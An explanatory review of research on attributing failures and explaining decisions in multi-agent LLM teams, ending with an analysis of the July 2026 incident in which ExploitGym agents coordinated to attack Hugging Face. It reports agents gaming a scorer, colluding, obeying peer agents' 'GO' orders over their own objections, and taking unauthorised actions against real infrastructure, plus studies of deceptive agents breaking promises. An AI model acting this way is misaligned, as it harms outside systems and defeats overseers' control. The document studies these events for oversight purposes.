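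Agents that belong to different organisations may not share a log. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the taxonomy to agents with private states and includes a type called "asserted capability". A partner that can't see another agent's prompt or tools has little to check such an assertion against.

### Finding the agent and step at fault

When a run fails, developers want to know which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. Finding this out is called failure attribution. Researchers usually define the decisive mistake as the earliest faulty step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The answer comes from the log, so the agents don't have to explain themselves.

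In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a team of agents that had to count the films two top-ten lists had in common. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12. Another compared the lists at step 16 but overlooked *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. The retrieved ranking included the film, so the mistake belongs to the agent that made the comparison. Deng and colleagues automate this kind of tracing by having a model map which earlier results each step used.

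*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) traces the final result backwards through handoffs. Its software links steps through assignments, mentions of an agent, changes of speaker, and recurring numbers or phrases. It then gives a language model the linked steps in detail and the rest of the run in outline. In the four main comparisons, this method was slightly more accurate than the best competing method and used 66% to 90% less text.

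Much of this research uses Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs in which experts had agreed on the agent and step at fault. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 of the runs came from teams assembled by software and 58 from Magentic-One, a team designed by people. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that a GPT-4o judge found the right agent in 43% of the runs by software-assembled teams and the right step in 30%. For Magentic-One, it found the right agent in 50% of the runs and the right step in 17%.

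Newer methods do better. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, have a model turn the log into a graph of what each agent received and passed on. A second model starts from a suspicious point in the graph and moves the blame to an earlier step only if the log confirms that the error came from there. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, instead train a small classifier to pick out the faulty step from its wording. The table sets their results beside those of Deng and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues:

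| Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, assembled teams | Bakish and colleagues | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | Bakish and colleagues | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Who&When, all runs | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Chen and colleagues' collection | Chen and colleagues | 60.6% | 27.6% |
| Chen and colleagues' collection | Duan and colleagues | – | 27.1% |
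| Who&When Pro | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro | Duan and colleagues | – | 90.9% |

The high scores all come from *Who&When Pro*, whose failures are artificial. Its designers replayed successful runs up to a chosen step and injected an error there, so they knew exactly where each failure began. But the injection also seems to leave traces in the text. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a classifier that reads the reasoning from one step at a time and can't compare it with any other step. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95% of runs of another. GPT-4.1, which could read the whole run, found it in only 59% of those 311 runs.

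On a different collection, a similar classifier found 66% of injected errors but only 20% of natural failures, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the injected errors and 55% of the natural failures. Duan and colleagues' classifier also relies on wording, which probably explains much of its drop from 90.9% to 27.1%. For natural failures, current methods name the right agent roughly 60% to 75% of the time and the right step between a quarter and just over half of the time.

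Even the figures for agents may overstate how well these methods work. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* scored steps by simple signals, such as error messages, repetition and drift from the task, and blamed the agent that acted at the highest-scoring step. This identified the right agent in 65.5% of the Magentic-One runs, slightly more than Bakish and colleagues managed, but it did much worse on the assembled teams (27.8%).

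### When the tester's duty changes who is to blame

Suppose the coder introduces a bug at step 4 and the tester approves the patch at step 6. Under the usual definition, the decisive mistake is the coder's, because correcting step 4 would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues' definition also considers each agent's role. If an agent's job is to catch such an error and it still could have, its failure to do so is the decisive mistake, so they would blame the tester.

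Both answers are defensible, even when the log is complete. A team that wants to hold agents to their roles has to write down each agent's duties before the run, including whose mistakes it must catch. Human experts also disagree about blame. When Chen and colleagues had experts label the runs independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent at fault and 0.64 for the step at fault, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

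Attribution doesn't show why the tester approved the patch. The tester may have misread the test report, skipped it, or noticed the failure and given in to the coder. The faulty step and the responsible agent are the same in each case.

### Testing "because I am the tester"

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript isn't enough to tell a cause from something that merely accompanied it. They want researchers who blame part of an agent's history to change only that part and replay the run from just before the decision, as *ReplayRCA* does.

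One change they list is to keep a text identical but attribute it to a different source. In an experiment they cite, models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory than when it appeared as the model's own thought. So a reviewer that explains a rejection by what a message said may be leaving out the effect of who seemed to have written it.

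The same approach can test whether the tester's role affected its approval. Researchers would keep the patch, test report and messages the same, and change the agent's title and duties separately. If the agent still approves the patch when only its title changes to "assistant", the title made no difference. If it still approves when its duties tell it to block any patch of that kind, the duties made no difference either, and the explanation "because I am the tester" is false in any useful sense.

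The result is reliable only if the restored run matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment, in which tools failed at random, at 24 points and continued from copies of each snapshot with a fixed program in place of a language model. Copies of the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. Agreement between copies is therefore not enough to show that a replay is accurate. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

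### Explanations from a simulator

Some researchers don't ask the agent at all. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, explain the behaviour of simulated self-driving cars, whose planning software gives no reasons. In their method, AXIS, a language model receives a description of the traffic and a question, such as why vehicle 0 moved to the left lane. It can then send the simulator four kinds of query:

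- **What if** makes a vehicle act differently from a chosen moment.
- **Remove** takes a vehicle out of the scene.
- **Add** puts in a new vehicle with a given start and destination.
- **What** looks up a vehicle's position or action at a given time.

The simulator runs the changed scene and the model revises its explanation, repeating this for up to ten rounds. In the lane-change example, vehicle 0 stayed in its lane when vehicle 1 didn't merge in front of it, and had no need to move when vehicle 1 was absent. The model could therefore use the reruns as evidence that vehicle 1 was the cause.

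Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten traffic scenes. Claude 3.5 acted as the evaluator in place of people. It rated how well each explanation agreed with an expert's, and used the explanation to choose a vehicle's goal and next action from four options. The table compares explanations that models wrote from the description alone with those they wrote using AXIS:

| Model | Correctness, 1 to 5 | Right goal | Right next action |
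|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With no explanation, the evaluator chose the right goal 56% of the time and the right action 53% of the time. AXIS improved the choice of goal for four of the five models but worsened the choice of action for three. The standard errors are about 10 percentage points, so several of these differences could be due to chance. The gains in correctness are probably overstated, because the researchers reported each explanation from the round that the evaluator had scored highest on correctness and preference.

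A coding team could use the same queries if it can replay its runs. A rerun can answer both "What if the test had failed?" and "What if the coder had sent no message?" Reruns would be slower than in a driving simulator because language models would have to generate every teammate's reaction, and those reactions would vary enough that each query would need many runs.

Games with rival players raise a further difficulty, because an agent's words and moves may be meant to influence the others. In *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2025) designed explanation methods that account for competition, non-binding messages, and moves that serve as signals. They applied the methods to three games and tested them with people in two: a version of Diplomacy without messages, and a three-player game like the prisoner's dilemma in which players could talk.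 They report that the explanations were effective and useful to people. But as Jacovi and Goldberg warned, people can find an explanation useful even when it isn't faithful.

### Sharing credit for a joint result

A "remove" query compares a run that includes an agent with one that doesn't. Such comparisons can also show how much each agent contributed to a result. Suppose a coder working alone passes 60 of 100 tests, a reviewer alone passes none, and together they pass 90. Removing the reviewer lowers the total by 30, and removing the coder lowers it by 90. These losses add up to 120, more than the 90 tests the team passed, because both include the 30-test gain from working together.

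The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids the double counting. It imagines the agents joining the team one at a time and gives each agent the average of what it adds over all possible orders:

credit for agent *i* = average over all orders of [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is the group that joined before *i*, and *v* is the number of tests a group passes. With two agents there are only two orders:

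| Order of joining | Coder adds | Reviewer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Coder, then reviewer | 60 | 30 |
| Reviewer, then coder | 90 | 0 |
| **Average** | **75** | **15** |

The credits add up to the 90 tests that the team passed. The reviewer gets some credit even though it can do nothing alone, because its corrections make 30 more tests pass when there is code to correct.

The calculation needs a result for every possible group. Ten agents can form 1,024 groups (counting the empty one), and each group would have to run several times to average out random variation. The result also depends on what happens to a missing agent's work. A coder that is told there is no reviewer may check its own code more carefully, which would lower the reviewer's credit.

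*Shapley-Coop* (2025) applies the idea to self-interested agents built on language models. The agents reason in writing about what each would add to the joint result, use this to negotiate prices for their work, and redistribute the reward after the task. This can give a self-interested agent a reason to help. But an agent's written estimate of its contribution is another self-report, and the agent has an incentive to overstate it. Comparing the team's results with and without that agent would be a better check.

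Credit measures an agent's contribution, not its motive. The reviewer gets 15 whether it corrected the code out of duty, for a bonus or because it always rewrites what it reads. Credit also doesn't measure whether an agent did its job. If the coder hands over a flawless patch, the tester adds no passed tests whether it examines the patch thoroughly or approves it unread.

### A record for one handoff

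A decision record is a structured log that binds an action to the role, evidence and reasons declared for it. In the *TriEx* poker experiments, the form dealt mostly with what an agent believed and intended. For a coding team, it makes more sense to start with what software can record by itself. This is an invented record for the tester's handoff to the reviewer:

| Field | Entry | How to check it |
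|---|---|---|
| Sender and receiver | Tester to reviewer, message 212 | Logs |
| Role | Tester, assigned by the coordinator in message 14 | Logs |
| Duty | "Run all tests. Block patches without new tests." | Logs |
| Input | Patch version 7 and the coder's request | Logs |
| Evidence | Test run 31 on version 7, 48 of 48 passed | Logs |
| Output | Approval of version 7 | Logs |
| Later event | Release of version 7 at 15:42 | Logs |
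| Reason | "The tests passed." | Intervention: rerun with a failing test |
| Effect of the role | "Passing on tested patches is my job." | Intervention: rerun with different duties |
| Effect of the output | "My approval got the fix released." | Intervention: rerun without the approval |
| Motive | "I wanted to unblock the team." | Self-report only |
| Doubts | "I wasn't sure about the error handling." | Self-report only |

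The software should fill in every field that the logs can confirm and copy the duty word for word from the assignment, because someone would have to check the tester's own entries against the log. Four of the fields include the version number, so a reviewer can see at once whether the coder changed the patch after the test run. The reviewer can also see whether version 7 contains new tests. If it doesn't, the tester broke its duty, even if it gives a good reason.

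The record should list an entry marked "intervention" as untested until the team reruns the handoff. A rerun requires the team to save the tester's full input, the model version and its settings, and the state of the tools. Rerunning every handoff would cost too much, but a team could rerun a random sample, along with any approval that later caused trouble. Because the agents would have no information about which handoffs the team would pick, the random sample would also give a fair estimate of how often reruns support their stated reasons.

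The only evidence for the stated motive, wanting to unblock the team, is the agent's own report, because nothing in the log or the prompt corresponds to it. Researchers with access to the model's activations might be able to test it, but most teams don't have that access. An entry that nobody can verify may still be useful. If the tester reports doubts about the error handling, the reviewer can inspect the error handling without knowing whether the tester had those doubts.

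## Does requiring explanations improve cooperation?

The tester shares a goal with its teammates, so a false note would hurt the tester too. Agents that work for different people or earn different rewards may gain by misleading one another, and requiring explanations gives them another chance to do so. The requirement helps only if the receiving agent can learn something from the explanation, or if having to write it improves the sender's decision.

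### When talk is cheap

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not itself reduce the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything, and the receiver cannot check it. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability. If she would be unhappy in a job that doesn't suit her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

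In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed cases where the two sides' interests only partly align. Suppose a coder agent asks a coordinator for computing time. The job needs between 0 and 100 minutes, with every length equally likely, and only the coder knows the length. The coordinator wants to grant exactly what the job needs, but the coder wants 10 minutes more. If the coordinator believed exact figures, a coder that needed 20 minutes would ask for 30, so the coordinator can't trust exact figures.

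A vaguer message can be credible. If the coder says only whether it needs less than 30 minutes or more, the coordinator grants the average for that range, which is 15 minutes or 65. A coder that needs 20 minutes would like 30, and 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, so it tells the truth. A coder that needs exactly 30 would like 40, which is equally far from both grants, so the dividing line falls at 30. With these numbers, the coder would not always tell the truth if there were more than two ranges, and if it wanted 25 extra minutes or more, nothing it said would be informative. More generally, Crawford and Sobel found that messages can convey more information when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

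An agent seeking approval is in a worse position than the coder. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, notes that messages convey nothing if the sender always wants a yes and the receiver can only say yes or no. If one explanation won more approvals than the others, every agent with something to propose would write it, and the receiver would no longer learn anything from it.

Checking helps because it lets agents send some messages only when they are true. A tester can write "the tests passed" about any patch, but it can attach the test software's record of a pass only if the tests did pass. Once honest testers can attach that record, its absence is a reason to doubt the claim. Random audits are a weaker check because the agent can still lie, though it risks a penalty.

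### What agents do with messages nobody can check

These models assume that senders lie whenever lying benefits them. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than that. Some language models also lie less. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had agents running Gemma 3 12B play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with or without free messages. Neutral agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, benevolent agents to avoid deceiving anyone, and deceptive agents to mislead others for their own benefit. Software reversed 10% of moves at random, so a defection might have been accidental.

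Neutral agents broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, while deceptive agents broke 84%. A neutral agent's message carried about 0.49 bits of information about its next move, compared with 0.02 for a deceptive agent's message. Messages also helped neutral agents return to cooperating after both players had defected, raising the chance from 9% to 22%. Since the players met again in every round, even a selfish agent had some reason to keep its word.

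Messages did more harm in a four-player game in which players chose each round between harvesting apples and cleaning up a shared resource. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 points per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while each benevolent agent's earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can stop cooperating with a partner that lies, but these agents couldn't exclude the liar from the harvest. The group's total rose from 10.18 to 11.27, so anyone looking only at the total would conclude that communication helped.

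Messages may also make an agent more consistent. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small models in four repeated games. When agents exchanged one sentence before each move, they switched moves between rounds 18.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% without messages. Joint cooperation and average payoffs also rose. But most of the drop in switching came from two models, Qwen and Granite, which switched in more than 90% of rounds without messages. For the other two, switching fell by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points.

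An explanation can also persuade without improving the decision. In *Who Convinced Whom*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate questions, and compared them with copies that reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. The other agents' reasoning generally influenced an agent more than their answers alone did. On questions with a known answer, debate raised the rate at which all three agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model. It improved accuracy by at most about one percentage point over a simple vote among the agents' first answers.

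### Does having to justify a choice change it?

Herrewijnen and colleagues worry that asking for an explanation can change the decision, and some evidence supports them. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models choose between gambles, such as a 70% chance of $100. The prompt asked for the choice alone, with a one-sentence reason, or with a short mathematical justification.

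Having to explain their choice in one sentence moved most conversational models, meaning those without special training in mathematical reasoning, towards the gamble with the higher average payoff. Asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back, but both kinds of explanation moved Claude Haiku 4.5 away from the higher payoff. More than half of the reasoning models hardly changed, perhaps because they work through a choice even when the prompt doesn't ask them to.

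These gambles involved no other player, so the results may not apply to cooperation. If the same shift occurred in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, having to give a reason would make agents cooperate less, because defecting always earns more. More reasoning doesn't guarantee cooperation, as o1-mini's free-riding in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiments showed.

Ge and colleagues didn't test whether it matters if a model explains before choosing or afterwards. Even a reason written first may come too late to affect the choice. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that had read the others' messages but hadn't yet written any reasoning, and made them answer at once. They looked at the cases in which an agent went on to change its answer:

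| Model | New answer already in place, after debate | New answer already in place, reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In many of the debates, then, an agent seems to have made its decision when it read the others' messages, and only afterward written reasons for it. A tester could likewise decide to approve code when it reads a confident message from the coder. Requiring the tester to write a reason before it approves would produce more text, but often wouldn't change the decision.

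Experiments with people are no clearer. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2016), students played a public goods game in groups of four. After each round they could pay to punish one another, then punish again in response. In one version, anyone who punished at this second stage had to write a message to the person they were punishing. Students in that version contributed an average of 15.42 out of 20 tokens, compared with 10.03 when nobody could write messages.

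However, the instructions didn't ask students to justify themselves, and many used the message to urge others to contribute. Contributions were about as high (15.03) in another version, where students could ask for a particular contribution when they first punished someone, so the benefit may have come from communication in general. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, another study of people, found no evidence that accountability strengthened the link between participants' reasons and their choices. Their reasons stayed private even when their choices were public, so nobody could hold them to those reasons.

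### The Trader and the Risk Manager

In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) tested explanations that the receiver can partly check. A Trader agent proposes a financial trade, and a Risk Manager agent approves or rejects it. Both run on GPT-4.1, one of the conversational models that Ge and colleagues tested. With each proposal the Trader fills in four typed claims, which are fixed fields that software can check:

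- whether the trade is meant to hedge (reduce an existing risk) or to speculate
- whether its risk is within the limit
- whether its net delta, a measure of exposure to price changes, is within bounds
- how confident the Trader is

The Trader also writes a text of up to 60 words. With probability *q*, an audit compares the claims with the facts, which the simulation generated in advance. In a second condition, the Trader submits only the trade.

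About half of the proposals were borderline, meaning hedges that complied with the limits but came within 8% of them. With claims, the Risk Manager approved more than 96% of these at every audit rate. Without claims, it approved about 9% when there were no audits and none when it audited every proposal. Joint welfare in the borderline cases adds up both agents' payoffs, after penalties and the costs of writing and auditing:

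| Chance of an audit (*q*) | Welfare with claims | Welfare without claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 1.61 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.54 | −0.07 |

Bańka and Chudziak attribute the gains to the claims being partly verifiable, not to the additional text. But welfare with claims was just as high when nobody verified them, and it fell slightly as audits became more frequent. Without audits, a typed claim is also cheap talk. The Trader always wants approval, so by the earlier argument its claims should have been worthless.

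The approval rule explains much of the difference. It is designed to reject borderline proposals that come without claims, except for a few whose figures fall comfortably within the limits, and these exceptions account for the 9%. Welfare without claims is therefore low mostly because of the rule. Every borderline proposal was compliant, so a Risk Manager that approved everything would have judged all of them correctly.

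Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they did not test free text alone. If the Risk Manager could have approved trades on the basis of a good written explanation, it might have approved just as many borderline ones. The experiment therefore can't show that typed claims work better than ordinary explanations.

### When does a false claim pay?

The borderline cases gave the Trader nothing to hide. Audits are meant to stop it from misreporting a trade that breaks the limits. Let *V* be what the Trader gains if the Risk Manager approves such a trade, *L* the penalty if an audit detects the false claim, and *p* the probability of detection. If the false explanation costs *C*F to write, misreporting earns on average

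(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* − *C*F

A truthful explanation costs *C*T to write and earns nothing, because the Risk Manager rejects the trade. Misreporting therefore doesn't pay when

*p*(*V* + *L*) ≥ *V* + *C*T − *C*F

The paper prints the two writing costs with their signs reversed, which would mean that a lie needs more policing when it is harder to write. The error makes no difference if the costs are equal, as they roughly are for two short texts. The condition then becomes

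*p* ≥ *V* ÷ (*V* + *L*)

Bańka and Chudziak tried three combinations of gain and penalty, each with a 30% chance of an audit. Only an audit can detect a false claim, so *p* was at most 0.3. The fourth column gives the average payoff from misreporting at *p* = 0.3, excluding writing costs. Bad approvals are the share of approved trades that broke the limits.

| Gain *V* | Penalty *L* | Detection needed | Payoff from misreporting at *p* = 0.3 | Bad approvals |
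|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1.1 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 1/5 | −0.5 | 0.0% |

In the first two cases, a Trader that cared only about its payoff should have misreported whenever it had a bad trade to propose. If audits missed some false claims, the expected payoff from misreporting would have been even higher. Audits could have deterred misreporting only in the third case, and only if they caught at least two thirds of the false claims they examined. Yet bad approvals were very rare in all three cases. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that audits constrained the Trader, but their model of deterrence can't explain why bad approvals were so rare in the first two cases.

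Other results also count against deterrence. In the main experiment, bad approvals stayed below 1% even without audits, when the Trader risked no penalty. In a separate test, each audit checked one randomly chosen claim. The audit failure rate was zero to two decimal places, so the Trader was almost never penalized, yet only 0.6% of approvals were bad. Bańka and Chudziak suggest that the threat of a spot check was enough. But 26% of audits failed when they checked all four claims, so this explanation would require the Trader to have been more careful under the weaker audits than under the stronger ones.

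They say in their discussion that the Trader deceived more without audits when the gain was 2 and the penalty was 1. This would be the best evidence that audits matter, but they give no figures for it.

The simplest explanation is that GPT-4.1 tends to fill in forms truthfully. Economists can represent this as a cost of lying, *k*, which lowers the probability of detection needed to keep the Trader honest to (*V* − *k*) ÷ (*V* + *L*). In the second case, *k* would have to be at least 1.1, more than half of the Trader's potential gain. Alternatively, the Trader may have given little weight to the payoffs. Each episode was separate, so it couldn't learn from earlier penalties. There may also have been few bad trades to approve, but the paper doesn't report how many proposals broke the limits.

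A better test would count false claims directly and vary the audit rate above and below each threshold. If audits deter the Trader, false claims should become much rarer once the chance of detection passes 1/3 in the first case and 2/3 in the second. The test would also use a Trader trained on these payoffs with reinforcement learning, because such an agent would be more likely to lie when lying increases its payoff.

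### What the audits verified

The audits verified facts about the proposed trade, such as whether its risk was within the limit. One of the typed claims, the intent to hedge or speculate, looks more like a reason, and an audit could only compare it with a label the simulation had assigned to the trade before the Trader wrote anything. Most real teams have no such label.

Even a correct label wouldn't show why the model proposed the trade, just as decision records that matched the facts in the poker games didn't show how the agent decided. A Trader whose assigned intent was to hedge might have proposed the trade because its instructions rewarded approvals, and "hedge" would still have passed the audit. The short text gave the Trader more room to state such a reason, but the audits covered only the typed claims.

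The Trader's motive may not matter for a single approval, because the Risk Manager needs to know whether the trade is within the limits, and it can learn that from a checked claim. The motive matters more when the Risk Manager has to trust the Trader with something the form doesn't cover. A Trader that respects the limits to avoid losses will probably be careful there too, but one that respects them only to win approval may not be.

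## What did agents' written reasons show in the Hugging Face attack?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 wrote down their reasons without being asked to explain themselves. The reasons appear in the text they produced before each action and in their messages to one another, and OpenAI kept most of these records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used them in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* to find out why hundreds of agents had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

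### How the attack began

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each task asks an agent to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not lead to the flag.

On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for help. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

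The agents soon worked out how to produce flags without solving their tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. So they wanted to learn how to fool the scorer, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they already had. But as in the poker games, a mistaken reason can be honest. An agent that wrote about needing to understand the scorer may have given its real reason.

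### Recovering the reasons

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of which were fragments of files. The transcripts contained the agents' actions and unedited written reasoning, and many ran to millions of tokens, so people could read only a small part. GPT-5.6 Sol searched all of the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as helping another agent when this did not benefit the helper's own task. It listed relevant passages, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then read the top-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up what they found.

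To check whether the transcripts were complete, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and had a model look for the agent that wrote each one. The model found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases, and the probable author but not the action in another six. The investigators concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

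An earlier collection of about 285 transcripts would have been a poor basis for conclusions about motives. OpenAI had assembled it by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators could use it to find the authors of only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. A more thorough search by OpenAI found the authors of 6.

Because the investigators knew who wrote the messages, they could also compare what an agent told the others with what it wrote for itself. One agent considered waiting to post a method on the board until it had used the method itself, because many agents using it might lead someone to fix the flaw. Anyone reading only the board would have seen that the agent posted nothing, but not its reason.

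### The motives of 100 agents

More agents joined the attack between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on July 11 than in any other hour. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined then, and tagged every motive it found for joining:

| Motive | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
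| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment by another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective, or reciprocity | 21 |

The tags add up to 367, or 3.67 per agent. At least 86 agents must have had both of the two most common tags, because 97 and 89 add up to 186. For an agent with both, the tags leave open what would have happened if one motive had been missing:

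| What drives the agent | Joins without hope of scorer information? | Joins without hope of solutions? |
|---|---|---|
| Either motive is enough | Yes | Yes |
| It needs both | No | No |
| Only the scorer matters | No | Yes |
| Only solutions matter | Yes | No |

All four agents could write the same reasoning and receive the same tags. A high count of a tag doesn't show why agents joined the attack either, because the tags cover only agents that joined. Agents had been discussing the scorer on the board for days, so those that stayed out may have been just as interested in it.

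The model also assigned each agent a primary motive. This was understanding the scorer or getting its code for around 60% of agents, and finding solutions or records of other runs for roughly 30%. These labels are judgements about which motive the text emphasised. To test them, researchers could tell some agents that the scorer checks only the flag and see whether fewer join. The investigators had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident.

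The two leading motives are also hard to separate, because a record of another agent's run might contain a solution and also show how the scorer had treated it. This may be why accounts of the attack differ. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), Hugging Face inferred from its own forensic evidence that the agents wanted solutions, while METR emphasised the scorer. OpenAI's technical report says that agents were looking for solutions. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that, in many cases, agents were still attacking days after they had found the right flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. Those agents lacked an acceptable way of getting to the flag, and either kind of information might have helped.

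The list of motives does not include following others, but one agent that recognised the attack as outside its task wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." As the attack grew, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90% of them soon joined it. Vaid's experiments show that a teammate's example can cause an agent to cheat, so imitation is a plausible cause here too. But the agents that joined had also just learned that the attack was working, which gave them a practical reason to switch to it.

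### Roles that agents gave one another

The agents on the board began to divide up the work, although their instructions covered only their own tasks and, unlike the tester in the software team, they had no assigned roles.

The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others, and 9 of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. The sample was small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

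Other agents became recruiters and looked for volunteers for risky experiments. During the attack itself, a different set of coordinators divided agents into groups, each working on one part of Hugging Face's systems. Agents also adopted shared commands such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, and named owners for particular pieces of work.

Most messages have a known author, so anyone with the records can check whether an agent received an assignment and what it did next. Twenty-five of the 100 agents were tagged for assignment or division of labour, and part of their stated reasons could be checked this way. The records could not show that the sender had any right to give orders. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems and wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline.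 The first agent called this an "authorization" and went ahead, although the other agent had no authority to give one.

The order of events suggests that the message changed the agent's decision. But the message contained both an instruction and a deadline, and nobody has rerun the case with only one of them.

Some stated reasons were true but meant very little. One agent announced a risky step and said it would go ahead unless another agent vetoed it, then waited only about 40 seconds. It noted that no agent had vetoed the step, which the log would confirm, but hardly any could have replied in time.

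Agents also had trouble knowing who held which role, because anyone could post under any name. On July 13, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, which let readers confirm that two messages came from the same agent. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one other agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

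### Giving up one's own task

Some agents accepted that they would probably fail their own task in order to get information for the others. For example, they tried to shut down the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether a modified copy would replace it. If the experiment failed, they could not restore the original.

Recruiters argued that many of these agents had nothing to lose. An agent that had seen its flag by illegitimate means called itself "poisoned", because it expected the scorer to notice and fail it. One such agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that its score was already lost, that the result could save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. The first agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It also mentioned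 the value of the information to others and its own poor chances. It apparently decided to run the experiment, but the investigators couldn't confirm that the experiment took place.

This agent gave at least three reasons: it had made a promise, others would benefit, and it would lose little itself. The last reason was false, because the scorer checked only the flag and a poisoned agent already had what it needed to pass. Agents that gave up their runs may therefore have sacrificed much more than they thought, and their reasoning describes a smaller sacrifice than their actions would suggest.

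The risk to their own tasks does seem to have mattered to some agents. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment on the scorer later prepared to run a more ambitious version itself. It estimated the risk to its own task at more than 10%, judged the likely benefit to be smaller, and removed the experiment minutes before submitting its answer. If agents volunteered mainly because they thought they had already failed, poisoned agents should have volunteered more often than the rest, which could be checked in the records.

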